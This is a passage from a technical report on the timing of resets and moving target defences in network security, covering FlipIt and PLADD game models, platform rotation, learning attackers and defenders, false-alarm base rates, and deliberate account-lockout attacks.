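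They also state that exponential timing beats regular timing against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy and average rate but gets no feedback, if an attack costs less than twice as much as a reset. Their formulas contradict this. When the two costs are equal, the defender's best score is 0.5 with regular timing and about 0.13 with exponential timing.

A defender can also reset so often that attacking isn't worth the cost. Suppose each attack costs the attacker as much as 10 days of control is worth to him. If the defender resets more often than every 10 days, even a perfectly timed attack loses money. An average gap of 10 days also deters the attacker under exponential timing. A defender who knows the attacker's costs and can afford this many resets therefore gains nothing from exponential timing.

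Random resets help if the defender overestimates how much control the attacker needs to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose she resets the system every 10 days, but an attack is worthwhile to him if it gains more than 5 days of control. With regular resets, he attacks after each one and controls the system nearly all the time. If she instead draws the intervals from an exponential distribution with a 10-day average, he does best by attacking about every 17 days, which gives him control 48 per cent of the time.

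Van Dijk and colleagues found in simulations that a defender can do better than with exponential timing by waiting a fixed period after each reset before the random wait begins. With a reset cost of 5 time units and an attack cost of 10, the best exponential policy resets every 10 units on average and scores 0.5. The best delayed policy they found waits 12 units, then about 6 more on average, and scores 0.72. It still deters the attacker, with far fewer resets. Over the range of costs they tried, the delay raised the defender's score by 15 to 140 per cent.

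The delay is safe in this model because an attacker has to pay for a move to find out when the last reset was. If he could see resets for free, he could attack after each one and expect about 18 units of control at a cost of 10. Something similar happens in US nursing homes, where inspections are unannounced but follow a fairly predictable schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that homes make less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approaches.

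### Adding an alarm

In these versions of FlipIt, the defender has no alarm. To add one, suppose the attacker retakes the system every d days, and the defender resets it at random an average of r times a day. While the attacker is in control, the defender also detects him at random, at a constant rate of s per day, and each detection triggers a reset.

The chance that he has escaped a random reset for t days after an attack is e^(−rt), and the chance that he has escaped detection is e^(−st). Both must be true for him to be still in control, so the chance of that is e^(−(r+s)t). Adding this up over the d days until his next attack gives the average number of days he keeps control:

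(1 − e^(−(r+s)d)) / (r + s).

At day d he attacks again and the count starts afresh, whether or not he had lost control in the meantime. Dividing by d gives his share of the time:

(1 − e^(−(r+s)d)) / ((r + s)d).

This is the formula that van Dijk and colleagues derived for exponential resets, with r + s in place of a single rate.

As an illustration, suppose he attacks every 30 days, random resets come once every 30 days on average, and detection takes 10 days on average. Then d is 30, r is 1/30 and s is 1/10. If the attacker is undetectable, s is zero. His share of the time is:

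| Policy | Detectable attacker | Undetectable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Random resets alone | 63% | 63% |
| Triggered resets alone | 32% | 100% |
| Both | 25% | 63% |

The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on whether the alarm works. Against the detectable attacker, the two single policies each use roughly 12 resets a year. The triggered resets do twice as well because they happen only when the attacker is in control.

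Whether to add random resets to the alarm depends on how burdensome each reset is. Against the detectable attacker, random resets save the defender about 26 days of lost control a year but require about 10 more resets, so they are worth adding only if a reset is less burdensome than losing 2.7 days of control. Against the undetectable attacker, they save 134 days for 12 extra resets, or 11 days each. If a reset is as burdensome as losing 5 days of control, random resets are worth adding only if the defender thinks the chance that the attacker is undetectable is above about 23 per cent.

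False alarms change this calculation. If they occur once a month, at times unrelated to the attacker, and each one triggers a full reset, the defender is in effect already following the random policy. These resets take as much effort as deliberate random ones, and they also remove undetected intruders.

The formula also assumes that detection is memoryless, so the alarm will catch any detectable intrusion that lasts long enough. Real alarms often catch some intrusions immediately and never catch others. If the alarm immediately catches half of all break-ins and misses the rest, triggered resets alone leave the attacker in control half of the time. Adding random resets reduces this to 32 per cent, a drop of 18 percentage points, compared with 7 in the original example.

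Finally, the formula treats the attacker's 30-day interval as fixed. If he attacks every 10 days instead, his share under the combined policy rises from 25 to 55 per cent. How often he attacks depends on what each attack costs him. By the conditions that van Dijk and colleagues derive, attacking about every 30 days is his best reply to either single policy if an attack costs him the equivalent of 7.9 days of control. If he is detectable, this attacker would give up under the combined policy, because he would keep control for only 7.5 days on average, which is less than an attack costs him. The combined policy can therefore achieve more than the table suggests, but only if the defender's estimate of the attacker's costs is about right.

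### Responding to a good alarm

Even a perfect alarm does not make every response worthwhile. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, describes a system that is either normal, under attack or breached, and a defender who always knows which. Each day she can wait, take countermeasures against an attack or reset the system. (Kreidl wrote the paper in 2010, and a journal rejected it because its reviewers considered the model too simple.)

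Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of beginning on any normal day and a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on each day it continues. Countermeasures have a 50 per cent chance of stopping it each day. A reset costs 10 and always works, and an attack does no harm until it succeeds. By Kreidl's formulas, the average daily cost is 0.48 if the defender resets only after a breach and 0.91 if she resets at the first sign of an attack. Using countermeasures has the lowest average cost only if they cost less than about 2.6 per day of use.

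Waiting does well here partly because a breach causes no loss in the model if a reset follows at once. In practice, a thief may already have copied the merger papers by then. Kreidl also shows that if resets sometimes fail and a lasting breach would be catastrophic, the defender should reset as soon as an attack begins. In this model she always knows when the system is safe, so resetting it when it is not under attack is never the best policy. Random resets would therefore help only if the alarm could fail.

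Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, allow for an imperfect alarm. They consider a service that runs as several copies on different machines. A controller on each machine uses the number of alerts to update the probability that an attacker has taken over its copy. It replaces the copy when this probability passes a threshold, or when a maximum time has passed since the last replacement. Hammar and Stadler prove that a threshold rule is optimal in their model. On an emulated network with ten types of intrusion, their system kept the service available more of the time, at lower cost, than existing designs.

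The maximum time limits how long an undetected intruder can stay, as a random reset would, but the intruder could learn this deadline. The model cannot show whether that matters, because its attacker does not choose when to attack. Each healthy machine has a fixed, known chance of being compromised in each period, no matter how long ago the last replacement was.

### Time to prepare and learn

In FlipIt, the attacker takes control as soon as he moves. Real attackers usually need time to scan a network, find a weakness and exploit it, and the defender may make a change before they finish. In tests reported in *MTD-Playground* (2026), scanning an undefended network took 15 to 17 seconds. Attacks succeeded 4 to 20 per cent of the time when the network changed every 10 seconds, and 54 to 73 per cent of the time when it changed every 30 seconds.

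*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) describes a game that adds preparation time to FlipIt. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, developed the game, whose name is short for Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender. An attack takes a random time to succeed, and it costs a fixed amount to start plus a running cost for as long as it continues. Unlike the attacker in FlipIt, the attacker in PLADD notices as soon as he loses control and can start again at once.

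Regular resets become attractive again when attacks take time to prepare. Suppose resets come every 30 days and an attack takes 30 days on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. By Jones and colleagues' formula, the attacker has control 37 per cent of the time. If the gaps between resets are exponentially distributed with the same average, he has control 50 per cent of the time, because he and the defender each keep it for 30 days on average before losing it. He sees resets happen and doesn't need to predict them, so randomness only makes their spacing uneven. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) cites an earlier proof by Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags that regular resets are a best reply to an attacker who sees every reset immediately but needs a random time to break in.

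However, an attacker whose preparation time is predictable can exploit regular resets. Suppose resets come every 40 days, an attack always takes 30 days, and a reset does not interrupt an attack in progress. An attacker who starts as soon as he loses control has the system for the last 10 days of every 40. If he instead waits a little over 10 days before starting, he finishes just after the next reset and keeps control for almost 40 days out of 80, nearly doubling his share with half as many attacks. Jones and colleagues prove that waiting never helps him if an attack is always at least as likely to succeed sooner as later, which includes the memoryless case.

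PLADD also lets the attacker learn. After one success, his later attacks take less time on average because he knows the system. The defender therefore has two kinds of reset. A "take" removes the attacker but leaves his knowledge useful, like restoring a server from a copy with the same flaw. A "morph", which usually costs more, removes him, cancels any attack in progress and makes his knowledge useless, as replacing the server's software with a different program might.

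Jones and colleagues look for the cheapest resets that would make a rational attacker give up. They prefer this to the usual search for an equilibrium, which they say often leaves the defender in a "strange loss equilibrium state" that no serious owner would accept. Let α be the cost of starting an attack, β its running cost per unit of time, λ the rate at which attacks succeed and τ the time between takes. If attack times are memoryless, the attacker's average profit between two takes is

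τ − (α + (1 + β)/λ)(1 − e^(−λτ)).

The defender chooses τ to make this zero. (The condition appears in the report with a plus sign before the exponential, but the derivation and the worked examples require a minus.)

In their examples, a take costs 1, a morph costs 3, α is 1 and β is 0.2. An attacker who knows the system needs 10 time units on average to break in, and a take every 5.5 units is enough to deter him. The defender then scores 1 − 1/5.5, or 0.82. If he would need 100 units without that knowledge, a morph every 43 units is enough, and she scores 0.93. If he would need only 20 units, she must morph about every 11.5 units and scores 0.74, so she should use takes. A morph, which costs three times as much as a take, is worth using only if the attacker would need a long time to replace the knowledge it destroys.

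Jones and colleagues found that morphs added no value across many combinations of costs and attack times. Where morphs did add value, the best policy usually switched abruptly from never using them to using them as often as possible, though the switch was more gradual when attack costs were very low. In a search with memoryless attack times and freely chosen gaps between resets, no mixture of these two policies did better than the better policy alone. The researchers still suggest mixing them when their scores are close, to make the next move harder to predict.

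These results depend on the attacker's costs. If attacks cost him nothing, no reset interval reduces his profit to zero, and he never gives up. A defender who resets every 5.5 time units is then without control 23 per cent of the time and scores 0.59 instead of the 0.82 she expected. Jones and colleagues say the model would need to be calibrated with real scenarios and data before it could be used in practice.

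### Timing against an unknown attacker

Several later models keep the assumption of memoryless resets and focus on where the defender should look when she acts. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) assume that an attacker is already somewhere in a network and moves towards a critical machine between the defender's visits. She chooses which points to protect, and the attacker may know her choice exactly, hold uncertain beliefs about it or know nothing about it. Kouam and Rass compare these cases to measure the value of hiding the choice, but do not test whether exponential timing is better than a schedule.

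*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compares the effects of timing and placement in an earlier version of this game, using the MiR100, a mobile industrial robot. When the average gap between random checks rose from one time unit to three, the attacker's chance of reaching the target rose from 2.4 to 4.1 per cent if the defender chose the best places to check. If the defender used a simpler rule to choose them, the chance rose from 11 to 19 per cent. Checking the best places every three units on average was therefore more effective than using the simpler rule and checking every unit.

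*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider to the version of FlipIt in which players move at regular intervals. The insider may be malicious, careless or paid by the attacker, and the defender knows only the odds of each. Jiao and colleagues calculate a single reset rate that she can use without knowing the insider's type, so she doesn't have to change her policy whenever her suspicions change.

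To set that rate, the defender still needs to know the cost of an attack. When an attack costs less than a reset and the insider has no incentive to steal, the defender's best number of resets per unit of time is the cost of an attack divided by twice the square of the cost of a reset, as in the original game. If she underestimates the cost of an attack by half, she will make half as many resets as she should. Her best rate also falls as the cost of an attack falls, because she gains less from each reset.

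Zheng and colleagues instead have the defender learn the best interval between resets. She does not know how long attacks take, but after each reset she finds out whether and when a break-in occurred. Their method starts with long intervals because the defender can also tell from them how shorter ones would have done. If a break-in came on day 12 of a 30-day interval, a 10-day interval would have prevented it, but a 20-day interval would not. The method gradually discards intervals that perform badly, and they prove that its average loss approaches that of the best regular schedule.

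This method removes the need to know the distribution of attack times in advance, but that distribution must stay the same and the defender must see many break-ins. Zheng and colleagues have in mind companies such as Facebook, which they say received about 600,000 compromised log-ins a day and could pool what it learned from them. The defender must also discover each break-in by the next reset, so she cannot use the method to time resets against attacks she never discovers.

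## Simulations and test beds of changing networks

The models in the last section treat a change as a single move with a fixed penalty. On a working network, a change can also break services that people rely on. If a defender moves a database to a new address without updating the programs that read from it, staff lose access to it as they would if an attacker had deleted it. Engineers who build moving target defences therefore have to plan each change around the services it could disrupt. They use simulations and small test networks to find out how many attacks the changes stop.

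### The loop

*Towards a Theory of Moving Target Defense* (Zhuang, DeLoach and Ou, 2014) describes such a defence as a loop. Controlling software chooses a change and checks that the new configuration would obey the network's rules and leave the system able to do every job its owner needs. If the check passes, the software applies the change, waits and begins again. Otherwise it chooses again. For the file server, the software might pick a new address, confirm that no other machine has it and that staff can reach it through the firewall, move the server and wait an hour. The wait can be fixed or random in length, or it can end when an alert arrives.

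In *Model-Driven Situational Awareness for Moving Target Defense*, Jhawar and Mauw propose a loop in which the defender first gathers alerts and other reports, then updates her picture of the network, decides on a change and checks it before applying it. She has to keep updating the picture because each change makes her own records out of date as well as the attacker's. Jhawar and Mauw do not test this design on a network.

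In *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019), Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues divide a moving target defence into three parts: the set of configurations it can use, the rule for when to switch and the rule for choosing the next configuration. They found that many designs switch at a constant interval, often because the designers studied only the choice of configuration and left the interval to the administrator. Other designs switch in response to events such as a burst of traffic or an unexpected connection. One changes configuration only when its defenders learn of a serious enough vulnerability in the current one, so a vulnerability known only to the attacker does not trigger a change.

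### The entropy hypothesis

Many researchers believe that a moving target defence works better the more random it is. Zhuang and colleagues had heard this at conferences and workshops, and they restated it in terms of entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess the system's current configuration. If configuration s occurs with probability p(s), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

summed over all the configurations. A server that is equally likely to be at any of 256 addresses has an entropy of 8 bits, which means that a guesser would need eight yes-or-no questions to find it. If it spends half its time at one address and divides the rest equally among the others, the entropy falls to 5 bits.

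The entropy hypothesis is that the greater the entropy of the configuration, the more effective the defence. Zhuang and colleagues say that it still needs proof. They prove that entropy is highest when the defender chooses every setting independently and gives every value the same probability, but this does not show that higher entropy makes the defence more effective.

The formula also leaves out much that matters to an attacker. It depends on how often each configuration occurs, but not on the order or speed of the changes. A server that strictly alternates between two operating systems has an entropy of 1 bit, as does one that chooses between them at random with equal probability, whether the switches come every minute or every year. The formula also does not account for what the attack relies on. Eight bits of uncertainty about an address do not stop an attacker who gets in through a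 malicious email attachment. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet developed a theory of timing or of the attacker.

Adding configurations always allows more entropy, but it can make an attack more likely to succeed. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, consider an attacker who wants to stay on a machine for a time c while the defender changes its configuration at intervals of h. There are o configurations. He has an exploit, meaning a working method of attack, for any given one with probability e, and each break-in exposes him with probability p. His chance of success is

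(1 − (1 − e)^o)(1 − p)^i, where i = co/2h.

The first factor is the chance that the attacker has an exploit for at least one configuration, which rises as the defender adds configurations. The second is the chance that he completes all i break-ins he needs without detection.

For example, suppose e is 0.1, p is 0.02, and the attacker needs 24 hours on a machine that changes every hour. He succeeds 7.8 per cent of the time with one configuration, 13 per cent with three and 5.8 per cent with ten. The defender needs at least nine configurations to do better than with one.

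Adding configurations helps the defender here only because of detection. If p is zero, the second factor is always 1, and each new configuration only helps the attacker. The formula also assumes that he needs more break-ins when there are more configurations, because he has to wait for one he can attack, but waiting doesn't itself require more break-ins. If the number of break-ins depended only on how long he wanted to stay, extra configurations would help him at any detection rate.

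### Random refreshes and alerts on one network

In *Model-driven, Moving-Target Defense for Enterprise Network Security*, DeLoach, Ou and colleagues (2014) at Kansas State University tried random changes, alerts and a combination of the two on the same simulated network. The network was a military planning system with five virtual machines, which are complete computers running as software on shared hardware. The attacker starts from the internet and wants a database of military targets. He must take over a log-in machine, then a planning machine, then the database, and his chances of success are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Each step takes 100 units of time, and he can keep trying for as long as he holds a machine inside the network.

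At regular intervals, the defender picks one of the five machines at random and replaces it with a clean copy at a new address. The attacker's current step fails if the defender replaces either the machine he is attacking or the one he is attacking from. The system's design also includes random intervals, but the simulations used fixed ones.

In the last set of runs, the defender also has an alarm. The machines may communicate only along permitted routes, but the attacker tries the forbidden routes too. Each forbidden attempt raises an alert with a set probability, and the defender immediately replaces the machine it came from. These are the numbers of successful attacks per 1,000 runs:

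| Random replacement | No alarm | Alarm detects 15% of forbidden attempts | Detects 25% | Detects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 616 | 276 | 166 | 32 |
| Every 200 units | 399 | 166 | 69 | 17 |
| Every 100 units | 181 | 72 | 38 | 5 |
| Every 50 units | 40 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Every 20 units | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(In an earlier set of runs without an alarm, the chart shows 216 successes at the 100-unit interval but the text gives 57, which seems to be a slip from another experiment.)

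An alarm that detects 25 per cent of forbidden attempts does about as well on its own as random replacement every 100 units, and combining the two does far better than either. The alarm is more effective than its detection rate suggests because the attacker tries three forbidden routes in every round from the log-in machine, so each round has a 58 per cent chance of raising at least one alert. He has a 60 per cent chance of taking the log-in machine and, from there, about a 30 per cent chance of reaching the planning machine before an alert removes him. His overall chance of reaching it is therefore about 18 per cent, close to the simulated result.

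The attacker's attempts on forbidden routes can set off the alarm, but they don't help him. To succeed on one, he has to guess which of 65,536 ports, or numbered entry points, the machine is using, and DeLoach and colleagues report that no such attempt succeeded. An attacker who knew what triggers the alarm could keep to the permitted routes, losing practically nothing and never setting it off. The "no alarm" column would then apply at every detection rate, and the random replacements would provide all the protection. About 616 attacks per 1,000 would get through with the alarm alone, and about 181 with the combined policy and replacement every 100 units.

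The combined policy also makes more changes, because the replacements that follow an alert are added to the random ones. DeLoach and colleagues do not count these extra replacements. With random replacement every 100 units, adding the 25 per cent alarm cuts successful attacks from 181 to 38. Doubling the rate of random replacement cuts them to 40 and would also work against a quiet attacker. But the defender would then be replacing machines twice as often all the time, whereas the alarm causes no extra replacements until an attack begins. This advantage depends on the assumption that the alarm never goes off by mistake.

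Zhuang (2015), in *A Theory for Understanding and Quantifying Moving Target Defense*, argues that false alarms would do little harm, because each would trigger a replacement no more disruptive than a random one. That is reasonable if false alarms are rare. But false alarms every 50 units would triple the number of replacements on a network that already made one every 100 units. The simulations don't measure what users lose during a replacement, so they can't show how many replacements would be excessive.

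Zhuang also suggests that random changes can hide the triggered ones, making it harder for an attacker to learn how the defence responds. The simulations do not test this, because the simulated attacker never tries to learn anything. He knows the network's layout and notices at once when he loses a machine, but he starts at an arbitrary point in the replacement cycle and does not time his steps to avoid the next replacement, as he could if he learned the fixed timetable.

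The success rates also apply to a single run, which ends when the attacker has no machine left inside the network. At 181 successes per 1,000 runs, an attacker who can start again after each failure has an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. Under the combined policy with the 25 per cent alarm, the chance is 32 per cent.

How often the defender needs to replace machines depends on how fast the attacker works. When he attacks one machine from another, each random replacement has a three-in-five chance of missing both. His step therefore has a 60 per cent chance of finishing uninterrupted if one replacement happens during it, and an 8 per cent chance if five do. The bottom row of the table looks like complete protection because five replacements happen during every step. If each step took 20 time units instead of 100, replacing a machine every 20 units would protect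 the network only as well as replacing one every 100 units does now, and about 181 attacks would succeed.

Test beds with real scanning tools have produced a similar pattern. Sengupta and colleagues describe an experiment by Thompson and colleagues, who rotated a server's operating system at intervals of 60 to 300 seconds. Rotating every 60 seconds often defeated network mapping. Rotating every 300 seconds was less effective against automated attacks but still worked against human experts, who are slower. Slower changes also let through far more attacks in the MTD-Playground tests.

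### Choosing the next platform

Researchers at Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre run by MIT, studied a defence that moves a running program between operating systems, because an attacker probably doesn't have exploits for all of them. The researchers' software, Talent, carries over the program's open files and network connections, and Zhuang says the move takes about one second.

Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014), in *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, assume that the defender can't detect attacks, doesn't know which platforms are vulnerable and never cleans them. In one of their examples, the attacker can break into three of the defender's five platforms. If the attacker needs only a moment of control, rotation helps him, because a defender who rotates through all five platforms is bound to reach a vulnerable one. A defender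 who picked one platform and kept it would have a 40 per cent chance of being safe.

Rotation can help if the attack takes longer. Suppose the attacker must keep control through three consecutive platforms. If the defender draws each platform at random from all five, the chance that three in a row are all vulnerable is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent. If she never uses the same platform twice in a row, the chance is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. If she works through all five in a fixed order before starting again, the chance is on average 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33, or 10 per cent.

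The fixed order has a larger advantage if the attacker needs to succeed only once, for instance to crash a satellite. As Carter and colleagues point out, random selection will eventually produce any possible run of vulnerable platforms, so an attacker who waits will succeed. Half of all fixed orders never put the three vulnerable platforms in a row, and a defender who happens to use one of these is safe as long as the attacker has no new exploits.

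Using fewer platforms can also help. If the attacker needs control for more than half of the total time, he always succeeds when the defender rotates evenly through all five platforms, because three are vulnerable. If she picks two at random and alternates between them, he succeeds only if both are vulnerable, which has a 30 per cent chance of happening. This reduces the entropy of her configuration from 2.3 bits to 1 but makes the defence more effective, contrary to the entropy hypothesis.

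A defender who knows which platforms resemble one another can improve on an arbitrary switching order, because an exploit for one platform is more likely to work on a similar one. Carter and colleagues compared five operating systems: CentOS, Debian, Fedora, Gentoo and FreeBSD. The first four are versions of Linux, and their code similarity scores range from 0.59 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. FreeBSD scores less than 0.04 against any of them. The researchers found that a fixed rotation chosen for dissimilarity was better than uniformly random switching against attacks that take time.

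Sengupta and colleagues say that the defender has to choose the next configuration at random, because an attacker can learn any fixed rule. But learning the rule helps the attacker only if he can use what he learns. If he lacks an exploit for FreeBSD, knowing that FreeBSD comes next does not help him stay on the system.

### Attackers who learn

But he can use what he has learned to decide which exploits to develop. In *Strategic Evolution of Adversaries Against Temporal Platform Diversity Active Cyber Defenses*, Winterrose and Carter (2014) simulated an attacker who learns to do this by trial and error. The defender has two platforms, and a game lasts 365 rounds. In each round, the attacker sees which platform is running and puts one unit of effort into an exploit for one of the two. An exploit takes about 100 units to finish and then works every time.

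The attacker has 30 strategies, each a small set of rules such as "if platform A is running, work on exploit B next". His strategies improve through a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution:

1. Each strategy starts with random rules and plays a full game against the defence.
2. It scores a point for every round in which it breaks in and for every exploit it finishes, less a small penalty for complexity.
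3. The next generation consists of copies of successful strategies (40 per cent) and new ones that combine the rules of two successful parents (60 per cent).
4. Small random alterations introduce rules that none of the parents had.

The simulated attacker never sees the defender's policy, but after 100 generations it has played 3,000 games against the same defence, more practice than most real attackers get.

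Winterrose and Carter tested four defences, each of which used both platforms about equally. Two switched once, halfway through the game, one starting with a fixed platform and the other with a randomly chosen one. The third alternated every round, and the fourth chose its platform each round by coin toss. The attacker did better against the defences that switched only once.

A rough calculation explains why. Against a single switch, the attacker finishes exploit A after 100 rounds and uses it for the remaining 82 rounds of the first half. He finishes exploit B after 200 rounds and uses it for the last 165, so he breaks in 247 times. Against strict alternation or the coin toss, exploit A works in only about half of the rounds between 100 and 200, which reduces the total to about 215. By this reckoning, frequent switching lowers the attacker's score by 13 per cent, and making it random doesn't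 lower it further, although the coin toss needs only half as many switches as strict alternation. Entropy can't explain the difference between the four defences, because they all use each platform about half the time and so have an entropy of about 1 bit.

These attacks need only one round to succeed. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014), by Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, used the five operating systems but required the attacker to succeed in three consecutive rounds to score. An exploit takes about 25 units of effort, and it works on another platform with a probability equal to the two platforms' similarity score. One defence switches at random among all five systems, without immediate repeats. The other rotates through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD in a fixed order. Both switch every round, so neither has the advantage of changing more often.

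The rotation has a clear advantage early on. If an attacker has exploits for Fedora and Debian but not FreeBSD, the similarity scores imply that his exploits will nearly always work on the other two versions of Linux, and that at least one will work on FreeBSD about 7 per cent of the time. Any three rounds of the rotation include FreeBSD, so he succeeds in all three only about 7 per cent of the time. Random switching leaves FreeBSD out of 45 per cent of three-round sequences, so his chance of succeeding in all three rounds is about 44 per cent.

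The attacker evolved strategies that put most effort into FreeBSD against the rotation, because it was certain to appear every third round. Against random switching, the attacker largely ignored FreeBSD and relied on sequences without it.

Once the attacker has exploits for all three platforms in the rotation, after about 75 rounds, he breaks in every time. The rotation therefore did better in games of 75 rounds, the two defences were about equal at 100, and random switching did better at 125. Winterrose and colleagues attribute the result in the longer games to the difficulty of predicting the next platform. But the random defence also has two more platforms, so the attacker would need five exploits instead of three to be sure of breaking in every time, and getting them would take the whole 125 rounds. A fairer test of randomness would switch among the same three platforms as the rotation,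 and an attacker with all three exploits would break in every time in that test too.

Predicting the defender's choices helps the attacker little in this game, because he tries every exploit he has in every round. Prediction only helps him decide which exploit to develop next. In a real attack, a failed attempt might raise an alarm, so knowing which exploit to use would be more useful, and random switching might work better than it does here. Neither Winterrose study could test this, because in both the defender detects nothing and never changes her policy.

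Colbaugh and Glass had earlier found that uniformly random switching worked best for a set of spam filters. Winterrose and Carter attribute the difference between this result and that of Carter and colleagues, which favoured dissimilar platforms, to the type of attack. A spam message needs to get past a filter only once, whereas the attacks Carter and colleagues considered needed continued control. To choose between the two policies, a defender therefore has to know how long an attack takes and how quickly attackers can produce new exploits.

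### Defenders who learn

A defender can also learn by trial and error. Sengupta and colleagues describe a general way to model this as a Markov game, in which both players act in each round and the next state depends only on the current state and their actions. For a defender deciding when to switch, the state can include the current configuration and the time since the last change. In each round she either keeps the current configuration or switches to another. She is rewarded for keeping the attacker out and penalized for each switch.

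Reinforcement learning is one way to find a good policy. The software starts by choosing almost at random, plays many simulated games and gradually becomes more likely to make choices that led to higher rewards. The resulting policy can combine all the triggers in this report. For example, it might switch platforms after an alert or a long quiet period, and choose the next platform at random. But including time multiplies the number of states. Five platforms and 100 possible waiting times make 500 states, and a network with many machines has far more.

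A defence policy trained to beat one simulated attacker may do badly against another. To guard against this, researchers can train the two sides in turn. They train an attacker to beat the current defence, add it to a list, train a defence against a mixture of the attackers on the list, and repeat. The defence therefore faces attackers trained to beat its earlier versions, but those attackers can use only the actions that the programmers put into the simulation.

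Li and Zheng use meta-learning to prepare a moving target defence for attackers who were absent from training. Meta-learning produces a starting policy that can improve quickly against a new attacker, whereas ordinary training produces a policy that does well against the attackers in the simulation. For each simulated attacker, the software makes a few updates to the starting policy and measures how well the updated version does. It then adjusts the starting policy so that the same few updates would work better. After deployment, the software updates the policy in the same way from its first encounters with a new attacker.

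The defender is therefore exposed while the software learns, and an attacker who needs to break in only once may do so before it has learned enough. Like the method for learning reset intervals in the last section, meta-learning depends on discovering break-ins. If the defender misses one, the software will record a success for the policy that let the attacker in and become more likely to use that policy again. Replacing machines at random, as in the Kansas State simulations, does not require this feedback.

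Hammar and Stadler's limit on the time between replacements doesn't depend on feedback either. But neither their experiment nor the Kansas State and Lincoln Laboratory simulations compared random, scheduled, triggered and combined changes with equal overhead against an attacker who knew the policy.

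## Attacks on the alarm, and the side effects of random change

In the Kansas State simulations, the defender had an alarm that never went off by mistake. On most real systems, false alarms outnumber real ones. If software responds to every alarm, attackers can set off alarms on purpose and make the defender's own software do the damage. Attackers can't set off random changes this way, but random changes can confuse the people and programs that watch for attacks.

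### What a single alarm is worth

Suppose a company's network handles a million sessions a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The number of alarms a day is

(10 × 0.99) + (999,990 × 0.001) = 9.9 + 1,000, or about 1,010.

Only about ten of these alarms are real, so any one alarm has a 99 per cent chance of being false, even though the detector classifies 99.9 per cent of all sessions correctly. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are.

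A better detection rate barely helps, because catching every attack instead of 99 per cent of them adds only one real alarm every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 helps far more, because it leaves only ten false alarms a day, so about half of all alarms are real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this argument to a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that missed nothing would still need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real, and he expected staff to stop responding. He doubted that any detector could reach one in 100,000 and still catch half of all intrusions.

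Axelsson acknowledges that his inputs are subjective, and he did not test how staff behave. He does mention burglars' wisdom that the best time to get past a building's alarm is during the day, when the guards have grown used to false alarms.

Guards can ignore an alarm, but a program that disconnects every flagged session will cut off about 101 harmless users for every attacker. That is worthwhile only if stopping one attacker matters more than disrupting 101 innocent people, which depends on the response. If the program asks each flagged user for a code from their phone, which takes 20 seconds, a thousand innocent users lose between five and six hours of work in total. If it locks each of them out for four hours, they lose 4,000 hours. Either response stops an attacker who doesn't have the user's phone.

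The company could reserve the lockout for sessions that a second detector also flags. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first one's, both will flag about 9.8 real attacks and one false alarm a day. About nine in ten lockouts are justified, and the company misses only one more attack every ten days.

In practice, the two detectors' mistakes often coincide. An accountant who opens thousands of files from a hotel room at the end of the financial year will probably trigger both. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, the company will lock out about 500 innocent users a day, and only 2 per cent of its lockouts will be justified.

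A defender can also wait for more evidence from the same detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the optimal wait between an alarm and a response when few users are hackers. The optimal rule is often hard to apply, but a simpler, short-sighted rule behaved much like it in simulations. The simpler rule also did better than common practices such as acting after a fixed number of alarms. But waiting gives an intruder more time, so it suits attacks that take hours better than those that take seconds.

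### Alarms that attackers set off on purpose

MITRE's *Inducing Account Lockout*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists a high likelihood that attackers will deliberately lock other people's accounts.

In *Account Lockouts*, Liu, Squires and colleagues measured how many organisations are vulnerable to deliberate lockouts. They studied Active Directory, a Microsoft service that many organisations use to manage staff accounts. They examined 2,066 organisations and found a vulnerable log-in page on the public internet at roughly 58 per cent of the universities and 77 per cent of the companies. Many services may rely on the same account, so a single lockout can cut the user off from email and much else.

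Liu and colleagues also tried a lockout, because finding such a page doesn't prove that one would work. A multinational company with more than 5,000 employees let them attack a test account. Sending only 13 kilobytes a second kept the account locked for as long as the attack lasted, and the company had no means of stopping it. They tested only one company, though they say it followed the industry's usual practice.

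Changing the number of wrong passwords allowed doesn't solve the problem. The limits in the guidelines that Liu and colleagues cite range from five to a hundred. A low limit makes passwords harder to guess but accounts easier to lock. Asking for a second proof of identity doesn't help either, because the flaw is in the rule that locks the account. Blocking the attacker's network address fails if the attacker controls many machines.

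Liu and colleagues instead propose sorting log-in attempts into separate pools, so that failures in one pool don't lock the others. If attempts from a user's own browser or home router go into one pool and attempts from strangers go into another, an attacker can lock only the strangers' pool. Some versions work without the user noticing, while others ask the user to do something extra. The added delay was small in tests. This approach protects the user only as long as the attacker stays out of the user's pool.

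Other ways of limiting the damage have weaknesses that attackers can exploit:

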